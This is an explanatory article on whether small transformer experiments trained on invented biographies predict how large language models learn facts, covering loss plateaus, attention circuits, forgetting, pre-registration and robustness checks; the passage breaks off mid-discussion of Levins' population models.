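# Predicting how large language models learn from small synthetic training tasks

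## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Training the largest models costs so much that their makers can rarely repeat a run to test the effect of a change. Much of the evidence about how such models learn therefore comes from experiments in which researchers train a small network on data generated by a program, such as biographies of invented people. Whether the findings carry over to models with billions of parameters has to be tested, and the answer depends largely on what someone claims will carry over.

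### How training works

Before a model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss researchers report for a model is the average over many positions.

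After each batch of text, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses. Pretraining means running this procedure on a very large and general collection of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller and more specific collection, for instance to teach a finished model new facts.

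Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work on how a transformer recalls a fact about someone. Attention combines the pieces of the name, feed-forward layers store and return what the model has learned about that name, and a later attention layer picks out the attribute that the sentence calls for. Recurrent architectures replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update token by token. Their computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but everything they carry forward has to fit into that memory, whereas attention keeps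 every earlier token available.

Learning dynamics are the changes in a model's loss, abilities and internal mechanisms during training. To follow them, researchers save copies of the model at particular moments, called checkpoints, and test each one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers 1,418 checkpoints, including some from a transformer and two alternative architectures trained on the same text in the same order. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and loss value during training. They think the difficulty is that these components interact in complex ways.

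### Two kinds of recall

Many small experiments test recall of facts, which can mean two different abilities. Factual recall is producing a fact stored in the model's weights during training, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In-context recall is producing a fact stated earlier in the text the model is reading. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested in-context recall with five sentences, each giving the birth year of a different person, followed by a question about one of them. The names and years were random, so the model could not answer from stored facts.

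A small experiment on factual recall cannot replace one on in-context recall. Both tasks take a question and return a short answer, but an architecture can do well on one and badly on the other. In the runs that Allen-Zhu describes, recurrent models matched transformers on standard tests, which draw largely on stored knowledge, but recalled birth years given in the context less reliably when unrelated text separated the statements.

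Zucchet and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from memorization. A model that has memorized the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" can reproduce it, but the model needs knowledge to use the fact in wordings that were not in its training data, so they test their models on new phrasings.

### Why researchers use invented data

A synthetic task is training data generated by a program, so the experimenter controls its content, frequency and difficulty. The most obvious advantage is low cost. Allen-Zhu estimates that a synthetic run costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as training a model with billions of parameters on web text. Researchers can therefore afford to repeat an experiment with different random starting values, or to run ablations, which repeat the experiment with one factor changed or removed.

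Web text is also poorly suited to measuring any single skill, because it mixes so many. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, observes that some architectures reach a low loss early by memorizing quickly and then do badly on complex reasoning, so the average loss can favor the wrong design. For models with about 1.3 billion parameters, a size that university groups can afford, changing the random initialization or the order of the data can also move test scores by 2 to 4%, while the improvements that architecture papers report at that size are often around 2%. A generator avoids much of this by supplying unlimited examples of one skill at graded difficulty, so that even a very small model acquires the skill and differences between designs become visible.

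Control over the data also gives the experimenter a baseline. If a program drew every invented person's employer from a fixed list, the experimenter can calculate the loss of a model that has learned the list but nothing about any individual. The amount by which a model's loss falls below that baseline measures the facts it has stored about individuals. Nobody can calculate this baseline for real text, because nobody knows which facts the text contains or how far one follows from another. Small models also allow experiments that would take too much compute at full size, such as restarting training from scratch with one component taken from an already trained copy.

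Allen-Zhu compares this way of working to physics, with its frictionless planes and its hydrogen atom, as do Simon and colleagues. The comparison is fair, but it implies less than it may seem to. Simon and colleagues value simplified settings because they reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic systems, which is a weaker claim than saying the phenomena will be there. Similarly, a frictionless plane yields the law of motion but not the distance a real ball will roll.

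### The scale gap and the data gap

A small synthetic experiment differs from a large training run in two ways. The first is the scale gap, the difference in model size and training budget. Zucchet and colleagues' default model has 44 million parameters. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion, about nine thousand times as many, trained on 17 trillion tokens. That model activates only 13 billion parameters for any one token, about three hundred times as many as the small model has. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is even larger, with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time.

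Size could matter because a large network can represent solutions that a small one cannot. It could also matter because small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments*. A surprising result in a small model may therefore be due more to a badly chosen learning rate than to how models learn. They quote an earlier paper's term, "scaling gap", for the frequent failure of small-scale insights to transfer to production systems.

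The data gap is the difference in kind between synthetic data and web text. Invented biographies use a limited set of sentence patterns to state facts that do not follow from one another. Web text contains many thousands of overlapping tasks, and its facts appear at very different frequencies and sometimes contradict one another. Progress on one of these tasks may speed up or disturb progress on another, which an experiment with a single task cannot show. Lourie and colleagues also draw conclusions about ability from conclusions about loss by assuming that models with the same loss have the same abilities. The earlier work they rely on found this to hold as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but a synthetic experiment changes those data.

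Researchers who run these experiments often acknowledge that their results may not generalize. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which studies how a small transformer handles new combinations of familiar elements, lists among its limitations that generated sentences may lack the variety of natural language and that the results may not transfer to larger models. Zucchet and colleagues use the word "speculate" when they extend their findings to natural text.

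Simon and colleagues consider the objection that small systems are too primitive. They concede that building up to large language models will take considerable time, but answer that partial theories already help, for example by giving rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow. They expect some regularities of realistic networks to break down in small, handcrafted settings. If they are right, a small experiment can also miss something that every large model does.

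Researchers can narrow the gaps in data and scale separately, by training a small model on real text or a large model on a synthetic task. Without such intermediate experiments, they would not know whether a prediction failed because of the difference in data or the difference in scale.

### Five kinds of prediction

"The small experiment predicts the large run" can mean at least five things. Suppose a researcher trains a model with ten million parameters on generated strings of brackets and wants to use it to predict something about a large model trained on web pages and code. The examples in the table are invented.

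| Kind of prediction | Example, about the large model |
|---|---|
| That a phenomenon occurs | Skill at closing nested brackets appears abruptly, after a long stretch without progress. |
| The order of its phases | The model closes single pairs correctly before it closes nested ones. |
| The direction of an effect | More nested brackets in the training data bring the skill earlier. |
| Its mechanism | The skill depends on attention from the current position to the last unclosed bracket. |
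| Its size and timing | Accuracy on nested brackets passes 90% after 20 billion tokens. |

A match on one row does not imply a match on the next. The large model might well learn single pairs before nested ones because single pairs are far more common on the web, so the order could match even if the mechanism differs. Or the mechanism might be the same in both models but the timing off by a factor of ten, because the large model has to share its parameters among many other skills.

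In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text, and it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It scored 94% on test items of this type by step 925, but close to zero by step 3,500, because the more common "he" had displaced the rule. They then tested Pythia, a public family of models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All five learned the rule early. The later collapse was deepest in the smallest model and was gone by 410 million parameters. The predicted effect of size therefore had the right direction, but the exact magnitudes did not carry over, and the small model's collapse would have been a wrong forecast for the larger models.

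An accurate forecast of a model's loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast of its skills either. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of small runs and extend to larger ones. According to the model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of a family of openly released models, such a curve forecast the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, from runs that used 300 times less computation. This forecast of size and timing involves no claim about mechanism, and because the small runs used real text, it did not have to carry over from synthetic data to real data. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how the largest model in the same family would score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A standard scaling law fell 13 percentage points short of the true score of 25.9%.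 When the researchers gave the models graded hints, so that even the small ones solved some problems, the error shrank to under 3 points.

### What "reliably" requires

Large training runs produce thousands of curves, so a researcher who already has a small result can usually find one that resembles it, and a resemblance found this way is weak evidence. Small experiments reliably predict a given kind of outcome if researchers write down predictions of that kind before they see the large result, count the failures along with the successes, and find that most of the predictions came true. The predictions should also be more accurate than an informed person's guesses without the experiment. For example, an informed person could predict without a synthetic task that more training data about a subject improves a model's answers on it.

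Writing predictions down in advance is called pre-registration. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces the practice to clinical trials and psychology, and notes that a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS adopted a version of it in 2020. Pre-registration alone doesn't stop researchers from withholding a disappointing study, which is called the file-drawer problem. Registered reports go further by having reviewers judge an experiment's plan before any results exist.

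Li and Sreedhar recorded and dated every measure, threshold and directional prediction before reading the relevant data. They reported the predictions that failed, including one that missed its threshold by 0.008. When the measuring method had broken down, they counted the prediction as neither a success nor a failure. An earlier dated publication gives some of the same protection as such a record, but only for what it contained at the time. Allen-Zhu first posted Part 4.1 in May 2025 and added experiments in later versions, so anyone who compares its predictions with the larger runs has to check which version they first appeared in.

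## How a small model learns invented biographies

Zucchet and colleagues posted their study of factual recall on 27 March 2025 and revised it on 24 July. They measured a sequence of phases and the effect of changes in the data, and ran an experiment on mechanism. They also made some guesses about natural text, which have much less evidence behind them than the measurements.

### The invented people

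The data follow a method from earlier papers in the *Physics of Language Models* series. A program generates fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birthplace, a second city, a university, a major and an employer. It draws every value at random from a fixed list, so a person's university doesn't help predict their employer, and a model must store both to reproduce them reliably.

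The program turns a person into text using 25 sentence templates for each attribute, 20 for training and 5 held out for evaluation. For each biography it picks one training template per attribute, fills in the name and the value, and shuffles the six sentences. With 20 templates for each of six attributes and 720 possible orders, it can write about 46 billion different biographies of the same person.

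This variety strongly affects what the model learns. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a model with the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had one biography, the model correctly predicted the first token of an attribute in 96% of cases in the training texts but only 15% in new biographies of the same people. With five biographies per person, it reached 95% on new biographies. The model trained on one biography per person had memorized its texts without gaining usable knowledge. The five evaluation templates used by Zucchet and colleagues would detect this failure.

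Variety also slows learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a tiny transformer, with 4 layers and vectors of 32 numbers, on 100 abstract facts embedded in ten kinds of background sequence. The more kinds of background each fact appeared in, the longer the model usually took to recall it in familiar backgrounds. With very little variety, however, recall in unfamiliar backgrounds could fail no matter how long training lasted.

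By default, Zucchet and colleagues use a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens). They repeat their main measurements with other sizes and settings.

### The no-knowledge baseline

Most tokens in a biography belong to the template, so the ordinary loss would mainly measure how well the model has learned the templates. Zucchet and colleagues therefore use the attribute loss, which counts only the tokens of the attribute values, and the attribute accuracy, which measures how often the model predicts those values correctly.

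They compare both with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of a model that has learned the lists but nothing about any individual. If a list has n equally likely values, such a model does best by giving each a probability of 1/n, which results in a loss of ln n nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If a value takes several tokens, their losses add up to the same total.

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without knowledge, in nats |
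|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 70,000 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Second city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |

The average is about 6.8 nats per attribute. A model with this loss would name the right value about three times in a thousand. While the loss is above 6.8, the model may still be learning the lists, but any fall below 6.8 has to come from stored facts about individuals. Researchers also use the size of that fall to estimate how many bits of knowledge a model stores per parameter.

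### Three phases

In the first phase, the model learns the templates and the lists, and the attribute loss falls quickly to the baseline. The loss stays there during the second phase, a plateau in which the model is trained on every person repeatedly but its answers are hardly better than guesses from the right list. In the third phase, the loss drops below the baseline and accuracy climbs, including on the evaluation templates.

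The plateau gets longer almost in proportion to the number of people. Every training step processes the same number of biographies, so the model leaves the plateau after reading about each person roughly the same number of times, whatever the population size. Within this set-up, that lets us predict when the plateau will end. The rule is hard to apply to web text, where nobody can count the "people" and some appear a million times as often as others.

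Other groups have found the plateau with different data and models. Wang and colleagues observed it in their Pythia runs regardless of how many biographies each person had. Behnia and colleagues also report stage-wise learning of facts in their tiny model, although their background text uses only three different tokens. So whether the phases occur does not depend on the particular biographies that Zucchet and colleagues generated.

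### Replacing the attention patterns

A flat loss can mean that the model is learning nothing, or that it is learning something that does not yet improve its answers. To find out which, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model normally and saved checkpoints. They then trained a second model that used the attention patterns produced by one of those checkpoints and learned everything else from scratch. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much information each position takes from each earlier token.

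The second model learned the facts much faster with attention patterns from late in the first model's plateau than with patterns from early in it, and mature patterns nearly eliminated the second model's own plateau. The first model's attention had therefore improved between those checkpoints, even though its loss had barely changed.

Zucchet and colleagues write that the plateau "coincides with" the formation of attention circuits for recall. Supplying mature attention patterns is enough to shorten the plateau, but the experiment does not explain why a model takes so long to develop them. It also does not show whether the feed-forward layers have to make some progress before attention can improve, because the patterns it supplies are already finished. Other parts of the model could contribute to the delay too, since the experiment replaces only the attention patterns.

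There is some evidence that parts of a model other than attention can delay learning. Behnia and colleagues swapped components between models trained on more and less varied data. They traced failures of recall to the embeddings and the output layer together, and replacing only one of the two did not help. The slower learning on varied data came from the output layer, and it disappeared when they held that layer fixed. Attention may matter less for the delay in their model because their facts are pairs of single tokens, so it does not have to assemble a name from several pieces. Still, a researcher who finds a plateau in a larger model should not assume that attention is the cause.

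### Theories of the plateau

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, December 2024) had already proved that a very simple transformer goes through such a plateau. In the paper's task, each sequence contains a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", at random places among meaningless tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. Each relation has its own list of at most D possible answers, and no answer appears on two lists.

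The proof needs strong assumptions. The model is a single attention layer without a feed-forward layer. Its attention is linear, so it lacks the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to one. Each token has its own dimension, so tokens don't interfere with each other. All weights start at small, matched values, training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and every combination of subject and relation is equally frequent. There must also be many more subjects than relations.

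Under these assumptions the loss eventually goes to zero, but the model first passes through a stage in which it uses only the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all the capitals, because the weights for subjects are still close to zero. An intuitive reason is that with R relations and S subjects, a given relation appears in one sequence out of R and a given subject in only one out of S, so the weights for relations get a signal far more often. If all D answers are equally common, the loss at this stage is ln D, the no-knowledge baseline.

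The theorem requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects. With six relations (R) and about 70,000 dates on the longest list (D), the biographies would need around 18,000 people, although they break other assumptions, for instance by using the same cities for two attributes. The condition also seems stricter than necessary. Nichani and colleagues saw the plateau in an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, where the formula gives a minimum of 128 subjects. They saw a similar stage in a model with ordinary softmax attention. The theorem does not include a formula for how long the plateau lasts.

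A later theory does, for a different task. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, give a model T random vectors with d components each. The correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector, so the model has to learn which vector matters and what to do with it. Two numbers describe its progress: w, which measures how far the weights have moved toward the correct function, and Δa, which is the extra attention score of the last vector. Both start at zero. Near the start of training they follow

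dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa) / (√d · T)

dΔa/dt ≈ w / (√d · T)

At first Δa does not change at all, because w is zero. If the weights do nothing useful with the relevant vector, attending to it more does not reduce the error. Meanwhile w grows slowly, because attention is still spread evenly and the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the input to the weights. As w grows, attention starts to shift, which gives w a stronger signal, and from then on each speeds up the other. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is approximately

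½ · √d · T · ln(ε · √d · T)

so longer inputs and larger vectors lengthen the plateau.

This derivation assumes that attention scores depend only on the tokens' positions, not their content. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, trained on a more realistic version of the task, the effects had the same direction but different sizes. Doubling d lengthened the plateau by about 40% in the simple model and by a factor of about 2.4 in the transformer. The exponents also depended on the optimizer, the rule that converts slopes into parameter changes. Exponents that vary this much between two small models are too unreliable to forecast when something will happen in a large training run.

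The regression task contains no people either. If the number of people corresponds roughly to d, because both set how much the weights have to learn, the theory correctly predicts that more people mean a longer plateau. But it does not predict the nearly linear growth that Zucchet and colleagues measured on biographies.

Wang and colleagues explain the plateau by what the model learns about individual tokens. They too assume one layer with linear attention, and they represent each fact as a subject, a relation and a single-token object. They also assume that the weights storing associations learn much faster than attention, so they treat attention as constant while deriving how the associations change. In their account, the model stores how often each token occurs with each possible answer. The tokens of a template occur in the biographies of thousands of people, far more than the tokens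 of a particular name. The model therefore finishes learning what the templates imply when it has barely begun on the names, and until it learns the names, it predicts from the template alone.

To check this, they compared a Pythia checkpoint from the plateau with one from the end of training. The plateau checkpoint's answers to the same template were more alike, as expected if the model ignores the name. The theory of Nichani and colleagues predicts the same result, so the check cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

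The patching result is compatible with an explanation based on token frequency, even though replacing attention patterns does not make any name more frequent. In the equations of Wang and colleagues, the speed at which the model learns from a token depends on the token's frequency multiplied by the attention it receives, so more attention to names would also speed up learning. In all three theories, a token's influence on the answer is the product of attention and a stored association, and each factor grows slowly while the other is small. Zucchet and colleagues supplied the attention ready-made, so under these theories the plateau should be shorter.

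Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three reduce the model to a single attention layer. But the recall circuit in a real transformer needs attention at two separate stages, with feed-forward layers in between.

### Unequal frequencies and the warm-up

In the basic experiment, every person appears equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also tried power laws, in which the i-th most common person appears with frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ. An exponent of 0 makes everyone equally common, and a larger exponent concentrates the training on fewer people. The model left the plateau soonest with exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. In a population of 10,000, an exponent of 0.7 makes the most common person about 630 times as frequent as the rarest.

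The sparse-attention theory offers an explanation. When some inputs recur often in the training data, the weights quickly learn what to do with them. This shifts attention to the right place, which then helps with all the other inputs. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues derive that if the same vector fills the relevant position with probability p, the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 components and p = 0.25, it would be less than half as long. The formula did not fit their two-layer transformer, but repetition still shortened the plateau.

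They also found that repetition speeds up learning in a test of in-context recall, where the model reads pairs of tokens and then has to complete one of them. Making some queries more common sped up learning by up to a factor of two, and repeating the relevant pair within the context sped it up by up to a factor of four. Repetition has therefore shortened the plateau for stored facts, for facts in the context and for a regression problem. Among the results on biographies, this is one of the results more likely to carry over to large models, as long as one predicts only that repetition speeds up learning and not by how much.

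Unequal frequencies work best early in training but become a disadvantage after the plateau. Once the attention circuits exist, the model mainly needs to train on every person's biography often enough, and a skewed distribution devotes most of the training to people whose facts the model has already learned. Zucchet and colleagues therefore used a warm-up, in which they trained the model on a subset of the people first and then on the whole population. The model got through the plateau sooner, which left more of the training for storing facts about everyone.

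The length of the warm-up needs care because a model can overfit to whatever it sees most often. In the in-context task, a model that had seen too much repetition learned shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent value in the context, which failed on data without repetition. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which large language models overfit to repeated data during pretraining. So although some repetition is predicted to speed up the formation of a circuit, a large model trained on more repetitive text will not necessarily be better at the end of training.

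### Unseen people and new people

Training that teaches a model about the people in its data also makes it worse on people who are not in the data. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on names it had never seen and found that it began to give confident wrong answers, which they call hallucinations, at about the same time as it began to recall facts about the people in its training data.

A baseline model that spreads its probability evenly over 800 cities has a loss of 6.7 nats on an unknown person's birthplace. A model that instead puts 90% on one city and is right only one time in 800 has an average loss of about 9.0, so it does worse on unseen people than a model that has learned nothing about any individual. Nichani and colleagues use the word "hallucination" differently, for the stage in which the model has learned the relation but not yet the subject. Sampling from their model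 at that stage also produces plausible wrong answers, but its probabilities correctly reflect its uncertainty.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to large models. The biographies give complete and consistent information about every person, and the small model reads about each one many times. It therefore has no chance to learn that a name may be unfamiliar and that the best response is then to spread probability evenly over the possible answers. Web text mentions many people only once, so a large model gets at least some training in being unsure. The experiment gives good reason to expect large models to make confident errors about unfamiliar people, but almost no basis for estimating how often.

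When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model on biographies of new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original people. Wang and colleagues found the same with larger models. They trained the Pythia model that had learned 100,000 people on 20,000 others. Its accuracy on the first token of the old people's attributes fell from 95% to 9%, while its accuracy on the new people reached 94%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy on the old people fell from 95% to 25%.

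In their theory, the associations move toward values that depend only on the current training data, so facts that no longer appear in the data eventually vanish. Penalizing changes to important weights would slow this loss but not prevent it. In the experiments, Pythia ended at about 9% on the original people with or without such a penalty. Mixing in old data helped far more. When biographies of the original people made up 10% of the training text, with one biography kept for each person, the Qwen model scored 94% on them. With two biographies each for half of the people and none for the rest, it scored 83%.

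The form of the new text also affects how much a model forgets. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that added twenty invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The experiment used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After the last fact, the model answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had trained on repeated statements of each fact, and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples. Like the small model, this larger one forgot earlier facts, but the amount depended so much on the training text that the small model's figure would be a poor forecast.

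### From biographies to natural text

Zucchet and colleagues took all their measurements on invented biographies. In their discussion, they also speculate about three matters on which the experiments provide no direct evidence.

They suggest that models trained on natural text may go through similar plateaus that nobody sees. Web text contains many kinds of facts, and if a model learns each kind at a different time, the individual drops in loss could average out to a smooth curve. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) shows this effect on a synthetic task with ten levels of difficulty. The loss on most individual answers started on a plateau and then fell within a short interval, but these drops came at different points in training, so the overall curve gave little sign of them. Because this task was also synthetic, the result makes hidden plateaus in web-scale training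 more plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

The biography paper also considers whether the plateau could help to explain emergent abilities, the skills that seem to appear suddenly in large models. In later work on sparse attention, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues are more cautious. They note that most reports of emergence at large scale plot an ability against total computation, which combines model size with training length. An ability that appears at some amount of computation may need longer training, a larger model or both. The biography experiment covers only the effect of longer training within a single run. Simple networks without attention can also learn abruptly, so even a sudden jump during training need not have the same mechanism as the end of the biography plateau.

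The most practical suggestion is to use synthetic data early in pretraining. If a few often-repeated people are enough to build the circuits for recall, a developer might build them quickly with generated text and then switch to natural text. This goes well beyond the warm-up result, where the people in both stages had the same attributes, in sentences from the same templates, so the circuits from the first stage fitted the second exactly. The suggestion would work only if circuits formed on generated biographies also helped with web pages, which the biography experiments do not test. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues speculate that developers may already get some of this benefit when they include code, which has less varied syntax than other text, at particular points in training. They add that the idea needs more analysis at larger scale and on more realistic data.

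## What checks over size, architecture and hyperparameters establish

Planning a large training run around the plateau requires knowing whether it depends on the model in which it appeared. Zucchet and colleagues repeated their basic experiment with other training settings, two larger models and a recurrent architecture, and saw the same three phases each time. This is good evidence that the plateau is not specific to one small transformer, but much weaker evidence about models with billions of parameters, because every variant learned from the same kind of biographies and the comparison covers only the shape of the curves.

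### Six variations on one experiment

In the default run, the model trains for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies. The population has 64,000 people, so the model trains on about 32 biographies of each person.

| What varied | Default | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | five, from 0.0001 to 0.0016 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step | 0.1 | five, from 0.01 to 1 |
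| Batch size | 128 | five, from 32 to 512 |
| Number of people | 64,000 | seven, from 4,000 to 256,000 |
| Parameters | 44 million | 44, 163 and 400 million |
| How information moves between tokens | attention | attention, or the recurrence of a 2024 architecture called Hawk |

Zucchet and colleagues tried every value of the other settings with all five learning rates and, for most experiments, kept the learning rate with the lowest final training loss. This selection makes the comparisons fairer, since a design can look bad only because the learning rate does not suit it, especially a recurrent one. But it may favor short plateaus, because a learning rate that ends the plateau early leaves more steps for storing facts and so tends to reach a lower final loss. A developer who chooses the learning rate for other reasons might see a longer plateau.

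The researchers used five random seeds, which set the random choices in a run, for the main result and for the runs with different numbers of people. They used one seed for each of the other checks, because results had varied little between seeds and they preferred to use the computing time to test more settings. A plateau appeared in every variant, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so one seed each is enough to support the claim that a plateau occurs. Small differences in plateau length, however, could be due to chance. The researchers repeated runs with different seeds only for the transformer with 44 million parameters, and results for a larger or recurrent model could vary more.

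### What each check rules out

A learning rate can cause a plateau if it is so small that the model barely changes, or so large that the model may keep overshooting. The phases persisted over a sixteenfold range of learning rates, so a single badly chosen value cannot explain them. However, all the runs used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate during training and the same optimizer, which also matters in the theory of sparse attention.

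Weight decay might plausibly have affected the biography plateau because it may play a role in grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that in grokking, regularization, of which weight decay is a common form, may eventually make the network stop using an early shortcut. If the plateau were a delay of this kind, changing weight decay a hundredfold should have visibly altered the phases.

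The batch size determines how noisy each step is and how long the model goes without seeing a given person. With 64,000 people, each person comes up about once in 2,000 steps at a batch size of 32, and once in 125 steps at 512. The plateau appeared at both extremes, so it does not require especially long gaps between appearances of the same person. If the end of the plateau depends on how many times the model has read about each person, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps the plateau lasts. The appendix does not report the plateau lengths at different batch sizes needed to test this.

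The runs with different numbers of people show that the phases occur at more than one population size. These are the only runs in this group for which Zucchet and colleagues report how the plateau's length changes.

The larger models also went through the plateau. They might have skipped it if the cause were too little capacity in the smallest model, but even that model had plenty of capacity for the facts. The six attributes of one person contain about 59 bits of information, so 64,000 people amount to 3.8 million bits, less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. The check therefore compares model sizes where size is unlikely to matter much.

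Earlier evidence connected the plateau to attention, but Hawk, a recurrent model without attention, went through the same three phases, so an explanation that applies only to attention cannot be complete. Zucchet and colleagues propose a more general explanation. When the model predicts an attribute wrongly, training sends the error back along the paths that information took through the network. As long as little information from the name reaches the attribute, the error mostly changes how the model treats irrelevant words. A transformer has to learn to attend to the name, and a recurrent model has to learn to keep it in memory, so both could be slow to start.

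The result also fits a statistical explanation they consider, that any learner may have to read several biographies of a person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. This cannot be the whole explanation for the transformer, because ready-made attention patterns nearly removed its plateau without any change in the data. Hawk has no attention patterns to replace, so explaining its plateau would require a different experiment.

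### A change in the data that altered the outcome

In a separate ablation, Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of sentence templates for each person's biography from 1 to 16, and for each number they tried both a random and a fixed order of the six sentences. The random order was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in the templates. Order plausibly matters because a fixed order always puts the same attributes just before the employer, so the model can use them as its cue instead of the name.

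Varying the settings in the table over ranges of up to a hundredfold left the phases intact, whereas fixing the order of six sentences made a large difference to learning. The results may therefore not extend to web pages, which differ from generated biographies in far more than sentence order. The effect of sentence order also means that the choice of data helped to produce the result. Zucchet and colleagues write that they were looking for the simplest setting in which a model gains flexible knowledge by mechanisms similar to those of large models, and they designed the biographies accordingly.

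They did not vary the total number of templates. They also chose the held-out templates separately for each person, so a template that is new for one person is familiar from other people's biographies. In all the variants, a correct answer therefore shows that the model can combine a known name with a known sentence pattern it has not seen used with that name, but not that it could answer a question phrased in a way it has never seen.

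### What the checks leave open

The largest model has nine times as many parameters as the smallest, but a model with 8 billion would be another 20 times larger. The three sizes also differ much more in width than in depth, with the vectors that represent each token growing from 512 numbers to 1,536 and the number of layers increasing only from 8 to 12. These runs would therefore give little sign of it if a much deeper network formed its recall circuits differently.

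Apart from the learning rate, Zucchet and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults, though the batch-size check also lists five training lengths. The table allows 1,050 combinations of weight decay, batch size, population, model size and architecture, and varying each separately covers only 18 of them. This design can miss interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Model size, for example, could have no effect on the plateau with 64,000 people but a strong one when there are almost too many facts for the model to store. Such interactions are a real possibility, since experiments that mix invented facts into web text have found thresholds in model size.

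The most important gap concerns how long the plateau lasts. Two curves can be "qualitatively similar" in shape even if one has a plateau ten times longer. In their discussion, Zucchet and colleagues say that the time the model spends in the transition depended more on the data distribution than on model size. That may well be right, but they varied the population by a factor of 64 and model size by only a factor of nine. A fair comparison requires knowing how much the plateau changes when each of them doubles, which they report for the population but not for size.

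### Robustness analysis

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews a long debate among philosophers of science about what researchers learn when a result survives changes to a model. It uses a distinction from *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008) between three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives different numerical settings, structural robustness if it survives changes in the model's assumptions, and representational robustness if it also appears in a different kind of model.

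Most of the biography checks test parameter robustness, and replacing attention with recurrence tests structural robustness. The theorem by Nichani and colleagues is the closest thing to a check of representational robustness, but it also relies on the most doubtful assumptions, which are that there is a single task and that all facts are equally frequent.

The debate goes back to the ecologist Levins (1966), who recommended in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a problem be studied with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models agree, he argued, the result probably does not depend on the simplifications, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he wanted to show that species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Two of his models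 supported this, but both ignored genetics and assumed that evolution approaches the best possible population, so he added a third with an explicit genetic mechanism. The run with Hawk serves the same purpose by removing an assumption that the other runs share.

Levins also described a result that two models supported but that he did not trust. Both implied that populations with a high growth rate r are smaller on average. One of them was the logistic equation

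dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

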